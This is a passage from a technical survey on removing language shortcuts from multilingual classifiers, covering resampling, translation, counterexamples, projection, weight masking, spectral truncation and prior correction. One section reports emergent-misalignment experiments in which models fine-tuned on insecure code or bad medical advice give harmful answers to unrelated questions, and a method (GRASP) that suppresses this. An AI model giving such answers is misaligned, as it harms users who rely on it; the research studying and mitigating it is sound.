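This evidence favours resampling over group DRO for language, but only indirectly, because none of these experiments varied the language. Group DRO has another drawback in multilingual data because it increases the weight of any cell with a high loss, whatever the cause. If an encoder performs poorly on Swahili, group DRO will give Swahili more weight even when its label mix is the same as in the other languages.

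All these methods need a validation set with language tags and examples in every cell. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They concluded that knowing the attribute mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. They recommend trying downsampling first because it is faster and less sensitive to training settings. With weak regularisation, downsampling lost 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 12 for upsampling.

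If the attribute is unknown, a developer can weight examples by their words instead. Du and colleagues reduce the weight of a training example if it contains words strongly associated with one label. This made their models more accurate on adversarial tests, while accuracy on ordinary tests stayed good. At the 80% threshold they used for question matching, the method would miss the XNLI skew, because only about half of the examples containing a common French word such as "le" would be entailments.

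### Filling cells with translations

Translation can supply examples for a combination of label and language that has none. Floresca, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten Words*, built a dementia dataset with 1,000 English and 1,000 Filipino transcripts for each diagnosis. Translators produced all the Filipino transcripts manually from the English ones. They were told to keep repetitions, hesitations and false starts, which are signs of dementia. Machine translation tends to turn such speech into fluent sentences, so it could have erased the evidence for the label.

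A BERT model pre-trained on English and fine-tuned to detect dementia from English transcripts had an F1 score of 0.95 on English transcripts and 0.46 on Filipino ones. Its scores imply that it labelled about 88% of the healthy Filipino transcripts as dementia. Because all its training data was in English, it could not have learned to link language with diagnosis, so these errors reflect a poor grasp of Filipino rather than a language shortcut. After training on both languages, it scored 0.95 on English and 0.98 on Filipino. XLM-R scored 0.94 on Filipino after English-only training and 0.99 after training on both languages.

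The Filipino scores are suspiciously high. Every model that Floresca and colleagues trained on a single language did better within Filipino than within English, although a translation should not contain more evidence of dementia than its original. Even a simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored 0.97 in Filipino and 0.93 in English. The translators may have made the signs of dementia more regular, or they may have translated the two groups differently in some other way. In either case, part of the score could come from the translation and disappear with native Filipino speakers.

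The dataset had equal cells from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether translation can repair a skewed set. A small calculation suggests why it may fail. Suppose a developer translates every review in the French and English example into the other language:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| French, original | 400 | 100 |
| French, translated from English | 100 | 400 |
| English, original | 100 | 400 |
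| English, translated from French | 400 | 100 |

Each language now has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, so language alone doesn't predict the label. But a program that can also recognise translations could still be right 80% of the time, as before, by calling original French reviews positive and translated ones negative. Incoming reviews are originals, so this rule gives them the same labels as the old shortcut.

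Models can recognise translations, which tend to be simpler and more conventional than native text. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers reliably distinguished translated from native text and even identified the source language. Signs of translation are probably harder to pick up than the language itself, so a shortcut based on them may be weaker than one based on language.

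Some traces of translation also affect features that models use for the task itself. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, found that translating the two sentences of an inference pair separately can reduce the number of words they share. Models often treat shared words as a sign of entailment, so they may be less likely to recognize entailment in a translated pair.

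Translating only the missing examples is the riskiest option. Suppose a developer balances the French reviews by translating 300 negative English reviews and adding them to the 100 negative French ones. Every translated French review would then be negative, so the model could learn to predict the label from signs of translation. HaloGuard's developers did something similar when they translated only the harmful prompts. It is safer to make translations equally common under each label within a language. Here, the developer can also replace 300 of the 400 positive French reviews with back-translations. The model then trains on less native French, and the two kinds of translation may still differ slightly.

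*Translation Deserves Better* (2024) lists tagging translated text as another remedy from earlier research. In a classifier, this would do harm if the tag correlated with a label. For example, if the original French reviews were mostly positive, the model could learn to label French reviews without the tag as positive.

A test set made of translations can hide the problem. According to *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Park and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on translated data adapt to the traces of translation and score too well on tests that contain the same traces. Developers therefore need some native test texts in every cell, including those they filled by translation. They should also keep each text and its translation together, in either the training data or the test data.

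A developer can check for the new shortcut by comparing a model's outputs on native texts and their back-translations. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses such pairs to test whether language models that grade answers prefer machine-translated text. A classifier may have learned the shortcut if back-translation moves its predictions towards the label that most translated training texts had.

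### Adding counterexamples

Native counterexamples avoid these problems but cost more to collect. The number needed depends partly on whether a text's content determines its label. The feature-strength study started with training data in which two features always coincided, then added examples of the two missing combinations, labelled by the weaker feature. For both fine-tuned models and probes, the result depended on the number of these counterexamples rather than their share of the training data.

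A likely reason is that a model can memorise a few exceptions and still use the shortcut for everything else. With enough exceptions, learning the intended feature becomes easier than memorising them, however many ordinary examples there are. If this also holds when the shortcut is the language of the text, a developer who doubles a skewed dataset does not need to double the number of exceptions.

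This seems to contradict the formula for the ideal constant, in which the shares of the cells determine how far a language shifts the log-odds. But in the study, the intended feature determined the label of every example, so a model that had learned it gained nothing from the other feature. In most real tasks, the content leaves some labels in doubt, and the language remains useful for predicting those labels as long as the data is skewed. A few hundred counterexamples may then teach a model to use the content without stopping it from relying on the language in doubtful cases. To prevent that, the developer would have to balance the label mix as well.

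Filling only one of two missing cells may also work. The researchers tested this on all 663 pairs of features. For example, if the training data contained Spanish code and English prose, they would add Spanish prose, labelled as prose, and test the model on English code. The extra cell moved nearly every model towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats. In 69% of cases, the model also labelled the fourth cell correctly.

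The failures occur because training data from three cells still fits two rules. One rule is that code belongs to the first class, and the other is that only Spanish code does. The second rule gives the wrong answer for English code.

Recovery failed consistently when the shortcut feature was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended one. Most of these cases involved features such as lying. The third cell also had almost no effect when the shortcut was leetspeak. Like leetspeak, language affects nearly every word, so it may be similarly hard to overcome.

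The detection data has the same structure as these experiments, because the only missing combination is human-written Italian. Training on the other languages encourages the model to learn how machine text differs from human text, and it may apply this to Italian. However, the rule "everything in Italian is machine-written" also fits all the training data, and machine text is much harder to recognise than Italian. The 69% is therefore not a reliable estimate here, and even a small collection of human-written Italian would be better than relying on transfer.

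### Naming the task in the prompt

A generative model reads an instruction along with the text, so a developer can state which feature should decide the label. The feature-strength study tested this without adding any data. For a contest involving numerical detail, the training prompt defined both answers and told the model to classify a passage by how many specific figures it used and to ignore everything else. The control model was trained with a prompt of the same form that did not name a feature.

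Naming a feature in the prompt made the fine-tuned model rely on it more in the large majority of 1,326 conditions. This was also true in most cases where the model had favoured a competing feature, which is the situation of a developer with a language shortcut. But the shift is not always large enough to change the predicted label. The model relied less on some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when the prompt named them, perhaps because its reliance on them was already close to the maximum.

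The instruction had almost no effect on probes that averaged the activations over the passage, even though it came before the passage and could have influenced every token. The researchers conclude that naming a feature changes the model's answer without changing how the model represents the passage. A developer who plans to use a probe as a classifier that needs little compute therefore has to repair the data.

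The smaller model did poorly on features such as lying, but a model with 27 billion parameters responded well even to those. An encoder such as mBERT would probably respond much less, because it was pre-trained to fill in hidden words, not to follow instructions. With a suitable model, a clear prompt takes almost no effort to add and can be combined with any of the other repairs. But it does not change the label mix, so predicting from the language still lowers the training loss wherever the content leaves the label unclear.

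### Choosing by which cells are filled

The table of labels by language narrows the choice more than the type of model does:

| Training data | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell has plenty of examples | Downsampling within each language | Losing useful data |
| Every cell has examples, but some have few | Per-language class weights or moderate upsampling, with short training | Memorising the small cells |
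| One language lacks a label that others have | Native examples of that label, or translations spread evenly over the labels | Learning to recognise translations |
| Each language has only one label | Counterexamples in every missing cell, plus a prompt that names the task if the model is generative | Learning the language instead of the task |

A single dataset can need several of these repairs. In the detection data, a developer could downsample the English texts, weight the German ones and collect human-written Italian texts.

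## Removing the shortcut from representations and weights

A developer can also change the model itself. The average gap between languages, (w_ent − w_con) · (m_fr − m_en), is zero if the average French and English summary vectors are equal or if the classification head does not use the direction in which they differ. Some methods therefore try to remove the attribute from the vectors, and others leave it there and try to remove only the model's reliance on it.

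Removing the attribute is riskier, because an encoder sometimes needs it. The word "pain" means bread in French, so a model that could not distinguish French from English in its early layers would misread some reviews. The final summary vector needs less information about the language, because the encoder has already interpreted the words.

### Training the encoder against a language classifier

Gradient reversal adds a second head to the model during fine-tuning, which learns to identify the language from the summary vector. A special layer sits between the encoder and this head. It passes vectors forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient (the direction and size of the correction to each weight) by −λ. The encoder's weights θ then change at each step by

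Δθ = −η (∇L_task − λ ∇L_language)

where η is the learning rate. The language head gets better at its job while the encoder makes that job harder. If training succeeds, the head can only guess.

Entropy maximisation has the same aim but alternates between two phases. Tanti and colleagues first trained the language head alone for one pass through the data. In the next pass they trained the encoder and the task head with the loss

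L = (1 − w) × L_task − w × Σ log p(language)

The sum runs over all the languages, and the second term is lowest when the head gives each of them the same probability.

Both methods aim for language confusion, meaning that the vectors do not reveal the language. Language neutrality is stricter and requires a text and its translation to have nearly the same vector. To treat translations alike, a classifier needs vectors that are close to neutral, at least in the directions its head uses, and language confusion does not guarantee this.

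Both methods lowered task scores when Tanti and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on English alone, and it is doubtful that they removed the language. These are the results for natural language inference:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gradient reversal | Entropy maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score (F1) | 66.3 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
| New language classifier, Wikipedia texts (F1) | 97.2 | 1.5 | 54.3 |
| Match between clusters and languages, task texts | 6.8 | 18.8 | 20.0 |
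| Match between clusters and labels, task texts | 20.3 | 1.1 | 12.2 |

After gradient reversal, a newly trained classifier could hardly identify any language, yet the vectors grouped by language more clearly than after ordinary fine-tuning. The classifier may therefore have scored 1.5 because it failed to train, as may also have happened in the tagging experiment.

Jung and van der Plas tried both methods as remedies for skewed training data and report in a footnote that the methods "prevented the model from learning". They don't explain why or give the settings they used. Three explanations are plausible, but none has direct evidence.

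The first problem is that removing language information conflicts with learning the labels. In the skewed XNLI set, 75% of entailments are French and 75% of contradictions are English, so the correct labels carry information about the language. A language head given only the labels would be right 67% of the time instead of 50%. If the head trains on the task's own texts, the reversed gradient therefore penalises the encoder for representing the correct answer. A model whose predictions were independent of the language would have to predict entailment equally often in French and English, and could be right on at most 83.3% of the skewed training data. That limit is slightly above the 81.0% that mBERT reached on the balanced test after balanced training, so the conflict might slow learning but should not stop it.

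The training settings may have mattered more. Among the settings Tanti and colleagues tried, the best learning rate for mBERT was 0.000001 with either method, compared with 0.00001 for ordinary fine-tuning on inference and 0.0001 on tagging. For gradient reversal, the best λ was the smallest they tried. Jung and van der Plas list a starting rate of 0.00005 for their models. If they used it for these runs, it was 50 times the best rate Tanti and colleagues found.

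Finally, the encoder may have collapsed, producing the same vector for every text. That vector contains no information about the text's language or anything else that distinguishes one text from another. A strong penalty can keep training stuck in this state.

A developer could test these explanations by running gradient reversal on the balanced set with the same settings. If the model learns the task on the balanced set and fails only on the skewed one, the conflict with the labels is the likely cause. Applying per-language class weights to the language head's loss would then remove the conflict, because language and label would be unrelated in the weighted data used to train that head.

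Removing language information does not always harm performance. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) continued mBERT's pre-training with reversed gradients from language classifiers at every layer. Language identification became much less accurate, though the vectors still clustered by language family. Performance on other tasks did not change. That training used no task labels, so language could not correlate with them.

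### Projecting out a language subspace

Linear removal needs no adversary and leaves the encoder's weights alone. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, describe a method called LSAR. They run 10,000 web sentences per language through the encoder, average the vectors for each language, and put the averages side by side as the columns of a matrix M. They then look for the closest approximation

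M ≈ μ1ᵀ + M_s Γᵀ, with μ at right angles to M_s

Here μ is what all languages share, the columns of M_s are the directions in which they differ, and Γ records each language's position along those directions. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into its strongest directions, gives the solution. The corrected vector of a text is

a = e − M_s M_sᵀ e

With only French and English, M_s is the single direction from one language's average to the other's. Projecting it out moves both averages to the same point. With L languages, projecting out L − 1 directions is enough to make all the averages coincide.

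LSAR helped most in search, where the language of a document can outweigh its content. The table gives the percentage of correct top results on Tatoeba, a set of translated sentences in 36 languages, and mean average precision on the mixed-language pool from LAReQA:

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba | mBERT | 37.5 | 44.6 |
| Tatoeba | XLM-R | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Tatoeba | LaBSE, trained on translations | 95.5 | 95.5 |
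| Mixed pool | mBERT, English batches | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Mixed pool | mBERT, mixed batches (X-X) | 23.4 | 45.9 |

Without retraining, the projection nearly doubled the score of the last model, which had learned most strongly to match languages. Training with one language per batch did somewhat better, at 52. Subtracting each language's average from its texts reached 44.7, almost the same as LSAR, but this requires a language tag for every text, while LSAR applies the same projection to all of them.

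A stricter test suggests that much of the preference survived the projection. Xie and colleagues left only one right answer per question in the pool. The projection raised the X-X model's precision from 5.9 to 23.8 when that answer was in another language, but precision was still 81.6, down from 84.6, when the answer was in the question's language. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the model handles certain languages poorly, which no projection can fix.

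For classification the gains were small. Xie and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on English reviews and tested it in English, French, German and Japanese. Removing all the language directions raised accuracy from 74.7% to 75.2% for mBERT and from 80.3% to 81.3% for XLM-R, and left it unchanged for an older model, XLM. Because the training data was all English, the classifier could not have learned a link between language and label. The result therefore shows that the projection does little damage, but not that it can repair a classifier that has learned such a link.

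In principle, projecting out the difference between the French and English averages should help there. Once the averages coincide, the second factor in the gap formula is zero, and a linear head has no average preference for a label in either language. But the result depends on the texts used to compute the averages. In the skewed XNLI set, the difference between the French and English averages is the language offset plus a third of the difference between entailment and contradiction, because one of these labels is more common in French and the other in English. Projecting out this mixture would hurt performance on the task. A developer should compute the averages from translated pairs, or from a sample with the same label mix in both languages.

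### From language averages to concept erasure

Two methods erase any labelled attribute from a set of vectors. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the attribute, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing. The experiment on XLM-R showed that this can take so many rounds that the model stops working. LEACE needs only one step. It relies on the fact that logistic regression can beat a constant guess only if the groups have different average vectors.

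Punglia and colleagues removed ten directions computed from the averages of eleven languages. This should make all the averages equal, yet their retrained probe still identified the language almost perfectly, probably because they computed the directions on one collection of maths problems and tested on another. The averages were equal on the first collection but only closer together on the second, and a probe can exploit a small difference if it is consistent. Erasing language information using Wikipedia text may therefore leave it detectable in product reviews.

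Erasure can also make a model answer in the wrong language. *When Less Language is More* (2025) proposed removing language directions from the middle layers of generative models to improve their reasoning. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of this on maths problems in eleven languages. The most accurate version raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the problem fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Removing a single direction gave the best result on this combined measure, 64.2%, although they chose this version on the same problems they used to score it. A classifier outputs a label and so cannot switch to English, but the example shows why a higher score after erasure needs further checks.

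For search, Kim and colleagues replaced the linear projection with a sparse autoencoder. They switched off the features that were active in at least 99.9% of a language's texts, then converted the result back into a vector. This raised the average ranking score on one benchmark from 0.54 to 0.65, while using the autoencoder without switching off any features left the score at 0.54. The share of relevant passages in the top 20 rose from 26% to 68% for Chinese queries, but only from 18% to 20% for Russian. Like subtracting averages, the method needs a language tag for every text. In *Steering beyond Language* (2026), using a projection to remove language directions in Llama 2 improved matching across languages on three benchmarks. Amplifying those directions instead, as a check, made matching much worse.

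### Switching off weights that respond to the attribute

Instead of editing vectors, a developer can look for the weights that handle the attribute. *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (Sheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this for gender in a BERT model that detects dementia from transcripts. Most of its results come from 290 people describing the same picture. BERT's performance differed between women and men even when the researchers balanced the data, so the mix of labels did not fully explain the gap.

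The first method, the Extended Confounding Filter, fine-tunes BERT to detect dementia, then continues training it to predict the speaker's gender. It finds the 15% of weights in each matrix that changed most during the second stage and sets them to zero in the dementia model. An earlier version did this only in the classification head, which was not enough to mitigate the bias. Extending the filter to the upper layers did little harm to dementia detection, but performance dropped when it also covered the lower layers.

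The second method, the Dual Filter, trains two copies of the same pre-trained model, one to predict dementia and the other to predict gender. It then lists the weights that changed most in each. A developer can zero the weights that appear on both lists, those that appear only on the gender list, or all those on the gender list.

In one test, 17% of the women and 83% of the men in the training data had dementia, and the test data had the reverse skew. Zeroing 10% of the weights, chosen from those on both lists, reduced the gap in false-positive rates between women and men from 0.23 to 0.03 and lowered AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.80. For a screening tool, the smaller gap may justify the lower AUPRC, since false positives are healthy people who are told they may have dementia.

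The weights on both lists had this effect, which suggests that BERT used some of the same weights for dementia and gender. This overlap would explain why making the model fairer lowered its accuracy somewhat. Zeroing a weight also removes its pre-trained value along with the change from fine-tuning. Resetting the weight to its pre-trained value would undo only the change from fine-tuning.

The evidence is thin for such a large effect. A training set with this skew needs 200 transcripts from men with dementia, but the collection has only 66, so each appears about three times. The best filter also differed between the two datasets. Zeroing the same number of random weights would be a useful further control, since any damage that makes a model less confident can narrow a gap between groups. Sheng and colleagues judged the filters by the model's predictions, so the results concern its reliance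 on gender. Gender may still be readable from the model's vectors.

### Blocking one direction during retraining

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) present GRASP, a method that targets the model's reliance on the attribute and needs no labels for it. They argue that the pre-trained model may need the attribute for legitimate purposes, so the aim should be to prevent fine-tuning from adding new reliance on it.

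It works on the update ΔW, the difference between a weight matrix after and before fine-tuning. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds one direction u to its output, with a strength set by the singular value σ. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest.

GRASP has three steps:

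1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, keep the strongest pair of directions, u₁ and v₁, and discard everything else from this run.
3. Start again from the pre-trained model. At every training step, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along this pair: g ← g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ.

The strongest pair belongs to the shortcut only under certain assumptions. The shortcut must push the weights in the same direction in every example, differing only in size. The task has to be varied, so that its own push is spread over many directions. And the shortcut must surprise the pre-trained model, which makes its gradients large compared with those of the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that in this case

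|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖ / (α√r) − noise

where u_S and v_S are the shortcut's true directions, α is its average strength, ‖μ‖ is the size of the task's average gradient and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. A value of 1 means a perfect match. If the shortcut is twice as strong as the task and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8, ignoring the noise. If the task has only one direction and is as strong as the shortcut, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

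Their three experiments concern habits that a model picks up from its training texts. Two involve emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In the third, they fine-tuned a model on Reddit posts about money, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral, and measured whether its answers on other political topics moved to the right.

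| | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary LoRA | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: misaligned answers | – | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Same, coherent answers only | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code: success at the task | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice: misaligned answers, coherent only | – | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Bad medical advice: match with training style (0–5) | – | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Reddit: political lean (0 left, 1 right) | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
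| Reddit: quality of financial advice (0–5) | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The result on insecure code is the most convincing. The misaligned answers disappeared while the model kept nearly all of its skill at the task, which suggests that the blocked direction did not encode the task. With a version of GRASP that used labelled examples to find the direction, misaligned answers rose from 1.0% to 9.8% between the first and second pass through the data, whereas with GRASP itself they stayed at zero through the third pass.

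The Reddit result is more ambiguous. Fine-tuning had made the financial advice worse, so a method that merely weakened fine-tuning would both improve the advice and reduce the political drift, as GRASP did. An ordinary LoRA update, shrunk until it causes the same drift, would be a better control than blocking a random direction, because random directions hardly matter. If the model with the shrunken update gives advice as good as GRASP's, the choice of direction had no benefit beyond weakening fine-tuning.

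A language shortcut in a classifier fits these assumptions less well. French contradictions and French entailments push the weights in opposite directions, so the push differs between examples. The task may also not be varied enough, since a sentiment classifier chooses between the same two labels for every text.

### Cutting the tail of the update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, start from the same decomposition and do almost the reverse. They fine-tune all the weights, compute ΔW for each matrix, keep the strongest parts and delete the rest. This requires no retraining, only the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

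W = W_base + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

The experiments used three generative models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four datasets. In CivilComments, mentions of identity groups correlate with toxic labels, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. In the other three (MNLI, a set of question pairs and a fact-checking set), the shortcut is word overlap. The measure was the gap in accuracy between the majority group, where the shortcut works, and the minority group, where it fails.

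Truncation reduced the gap in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The reduction ranged from 23% on MNLI to 68% on CivilComments, and the best results came from keeping 5% to 20% of the singular values. The abstract reports up to a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction is about threefold.

Keeping the weakest parts instead reduced accuracy faster than it closed the gap, and keeping random parts gave results in between, so the effect depends on which singular values are kept. LoRA training at ranks from 16 to 256 did not reproduce the effect, so limiting the rank in advance is not the same as truncating afterwards.

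Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free, but the reductions they report are the largest available within the two-point limit on their evaluation sets. Choosing the cut this way requires a test set with known groups. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they chose the cut and measured the result on the same data.

They have not examined the singular directions themselves, and they note that truncation may work partly by returning the model towards its starting point. An untuned model has not learned the shortcut from the training data, so weakening the whole update would also reduce the gap. Multiplying ΔW by a constant below one, chosen so that accuracy falls as much as it does under truncation, would show how much of the reduction comes from weakening the update.

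### Whether the shortcut is at the top or in the tail

If the shortcut lies in the strongest direction, as GRASP suggests, truncation keeps the part that should be removed. But the two findings conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Truncation left between 32% and 77% of the gap in place, so a good part of the shortcut must have been outside the tail. With GRASP, blocking the strongest direction was enough in three cases, but weaker directions may also have contributed. The experiments also differ in at least three ways that could explain the remaining conflict.

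The strength of the shortcut is one possible explanation, but it is not sufficient on its own. Every example of insecure code came from the same malicious persona, whereas identity mentions and word overlap have many counterexamples, whose gradients partly cancel those of the other examples. A strong shortcut would therefore be concentrated in the top singular directions of the update, and a weak one would be further down. But Sun and Troitskii also tested the strongest shortcut possible, a marker in front of every negative film review and no positive one. On test data where the marker was unrelated to the label, the fine-tuned model was right 51% of the time. Keeping only the top 5% of the singular values raised accuracy to 87%, close to the untuned model's 88%, and nearly closed the gap. With the top 20%, about three quarters of the gap remained. In most of this model's matrices, 5% means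 about 45 directions, so the shortcut should have survived if it had been in the strongest one.

The training method is a better-supported explanation. In the LoRA updates for medical advice and Reddit posts, the strongest direction accounted for an average of 60% and 63% of the variance, respectively. In the fully fine-tuned models, 73% to 78% of all directions were needed to account for 90% of the variance. A rank-16 LoRA update therefore has no long tail of directions that could contain a shortcut, while full fine-tuning has no single dominant direction for GRASP to find. Sun and Troitskii favour this explanation, but their LoRA runs do not test it directly. They compared LoRA models of different ranks and did not remove the top or the tail of any LoRA update.

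The type of task may also matter. A persona affects nearly every word a generative model writes, while insecure code covers many different techniques, so the persona is more uniform. In classification, every example includes the label, but the shortcut helps with only some examples. GRASP's theory implies that the task would then take the top place.

A small calculation for the skewed XNLI set shows how content and language can also mix. It leaves out the neutral pairs and assumes that the content of a pair shifts the summary vector by c for entailment and −c for contradiction, while French shifts it by f and English by −f. Language and label agree (French with entailment, English with contradiction) in 75% of these pairs and disagree in 25%, a net agreement of 50%. At the start of training, the gradient of a two-label head therefore lies along the direction c + 0.5f, and language has the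 larger share if f is more than twice as long as c. A two-label head can only raise one label's score relative to the other's, so its update has a single direction that combines content and language, and deleting that direction removes both. Any separation has to happen in the earlier layers, where more directions are available.

A decisive experiment would vary one factor at a time on the same model and texts. French and English reviews would work well because translations allow the shortcut to be measured directly. A developer could train on label mixes from 60–40 to 100–0, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and have the model answer with either a label or a written assessment. After each run, they would add the parts of the update back to the original model in bands, from strongest to weakest, and measure how each band changes accuracy on balanced data and the difference in log-odds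 between a text and its translation. They would also test a uniformly shrunken update from each run for comparison. If the shortcut moves into stronger bands as the skew grows, the strength of the skew matters. If it moves when only the training method changes, Sun and Troitskii's explanation is right.

### Which methods researchers have tried on language

Of the methods in this table, only gradient reversal, entropy maximisation and linear projection have results for language. Only gradient reversal and entropy maximisation have a reported trial on labels skewed by language:

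| Method | What it targets | Attribute tags needed | Tests on language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal, entropy maximisation | The attribute | For training | Yes, and training failed on skewed data |
| Linear projection | The attribute | To find the directions | Yes, mainly in search |
| Weight masking | Reliance | For training | No, only gender |
| GRASP | New reliance | None | No, only personas and political slant |
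| Spectral truncation | Reliance | To choose the cut | No, only identity mentions and word overlap |

Linear projection is the easiest remedy to try for a language shortcut, because it takes minutes and can be undone. It should be applied to the summary vector, just before the head. If translating the test texts still shifts their predicted labels in one direction afterwards, the classifier is using language information that the averages did not capture, and retraining with per-language class weights is the better-tested option.

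## Correcting predictions without retraining

A developer cannot always retrain a classifier. The training data may be lost, or another company may own the model and provide only its outputs. The developer can still rescale the model's probabilities, or run the model on several versions of each text and combine the results.

### Prior correction by language

Prior correction removes the effect of a skewed label mix with simple arithmetic. For each text, the developer divides the model's probability for every label by that label's share of the training texts in the same language, multiplies it by the share wanted, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

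corrected p(label) ∝ p(label) × wanted share / training share in this language

Suppose a model trained on the skewed XNLI set scores a French pair as below, and the developer wants each label to have a share of one third:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Training share in French | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Probability divided by share | 1.10 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
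| Multiplied by one third and rescaled | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The prediction changes from entailment to contradiction. An ideal model would score the English version of this pair 0.18, 0.24 and 0.58, and correcting those scores with the English shares gives the same final row.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) derives the formula from Bayes' rule. Here the formula is exact if the model's probabilities are right for the training data and, within each language, texts with a given label look the same in training and in use. The correction then subtracts the constant that the language added to the log-odds.

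To treat translations alike, the developer uses the same label shares for every language; to get the most correct labels, the developer uses each language's real shares. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) tested the second option on coloured digits and chest X-rays, where the attributes were colour and the patient's sex. Classifiers corrected for the mix of labels and attributes in the new data did better than classifiers built to ignore the attribute, except where the attribute and label were unrelated in that data, so there was nothing to gain from using the attribute.

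If the real label shares are unknown, the developer can estimate them from unlabelled texts with the EM algorithm. The algorithm starts from the training shares, corrects the prediction for every new text, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate of the shares. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that this procedure, applied to well-calibrated probabilities, beat two methods that retrain the model. For a language skew, the developer would run the algorithm separately on the texts in each language.

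The formula fails when more than the label mix has changed. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied it to models trained on data balanced with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rarer class. The correction did not reduce the average calibration error, which went from 0.090 to 0.096. The formula would probably also fail for a model trained on the dementia corpus, because the healthy English speakers it was used on would differ from the Wisconsin graduates in the training data. The formula cannot be applied to human-written Italian in the detection data, because the training share is zero.

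### Setting the strength

Full correction assumes that the model learned exactly the constant implied by the training shares. If it learned only half of that constant, full correction would bias its predictions for French pairs towards contradiction by about 0.55 nats. A model trained with per-language class weights should need little or no correction, and full correction would skew its predictions in the opposite direction to the training shares.

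Tian, Glaser and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets*, therefore add an adjustable strength k:

corrected p(label) ∝ p(label) × (wanted share / training share)^k

Setting k to 0 leaves the predictions unchanged, 1 applies the full correction, and larger values strengthen it further. In the French example, contradiction overtakes entailment only if k is above 0.92. Tian and colleagues found that performance on validation data rose to a single peak as k increased and then fell, so a short search is enough to find the best value.

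The sample for this search needs the same label mix in every language, because skewed data would favour a correction that is too weak. A small sample may be enough to set one number. *RBCorr* (2026), which corrects language models' general preference for certain answers, used calibration sets of 100 examples. But accuracy is noisy in samples this small. With 200 examples and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points, about as much as mBERT lost from the skew on XNLI. Average log loss is a better guide, because it also reflects changes in probability that don't change the predicted label.

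The strength of the correction can be set from translated pairs, without labels. In the XNLI mix, the full correction closes a gap of 2.2 nats between the French and English versions of a pair. If the average gap in a real model is 1.1 nats, a strength of 0.5 closes it.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect and makes the full correction too weak. Sipka and colleagues note that neural networks often give overly extreme probabilities because they overfit their training data. If all of a model's log-odds are 50% too large, so is its language constant, and the full correction removes only two thirds of it. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the scores z by a number T before the softmax. A variant that works better before prior correction also adds a constant b for each label:

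p(label) ∝ exp(z / T + b)

The developer fits T and b on labelled examples with the same label mix as the training data, then applies the prior correction.

Calibration matters most where the training shares are very uneven. In the detection data, German machine texts outnumber human ones by about 19 to 1. Correcting to equal shares lowers a German text's probability of being machine-written from 90% to 32%, from 95% to 50%, or from 99% to 84%. A small error in the original score can therefore change the label.

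Rescaling predictions cannot make up for what the model never learned about the content. Sun and colleagues warn that a classifier that has overfitted to a shortcut is hard to adapt even after calibration, and they changed the training loss to prevent such overfitting. Prior correction is most promising where the training data had many counterexamples to the shortcut, as in the skewed XNLI set, but Jung and van der Plas did not try it on their models.

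### Averaging over edited inputs

Matton and colleagues propose counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA), which does not need the training shares. For each text, an editor produces one version per attribute value, such as one version of a biography about a man and one about a woman. The classifier scores every version, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the scores. If the edits are perfect and the weights do not depend on the original attribute value, the prediction does not depend on that value either.

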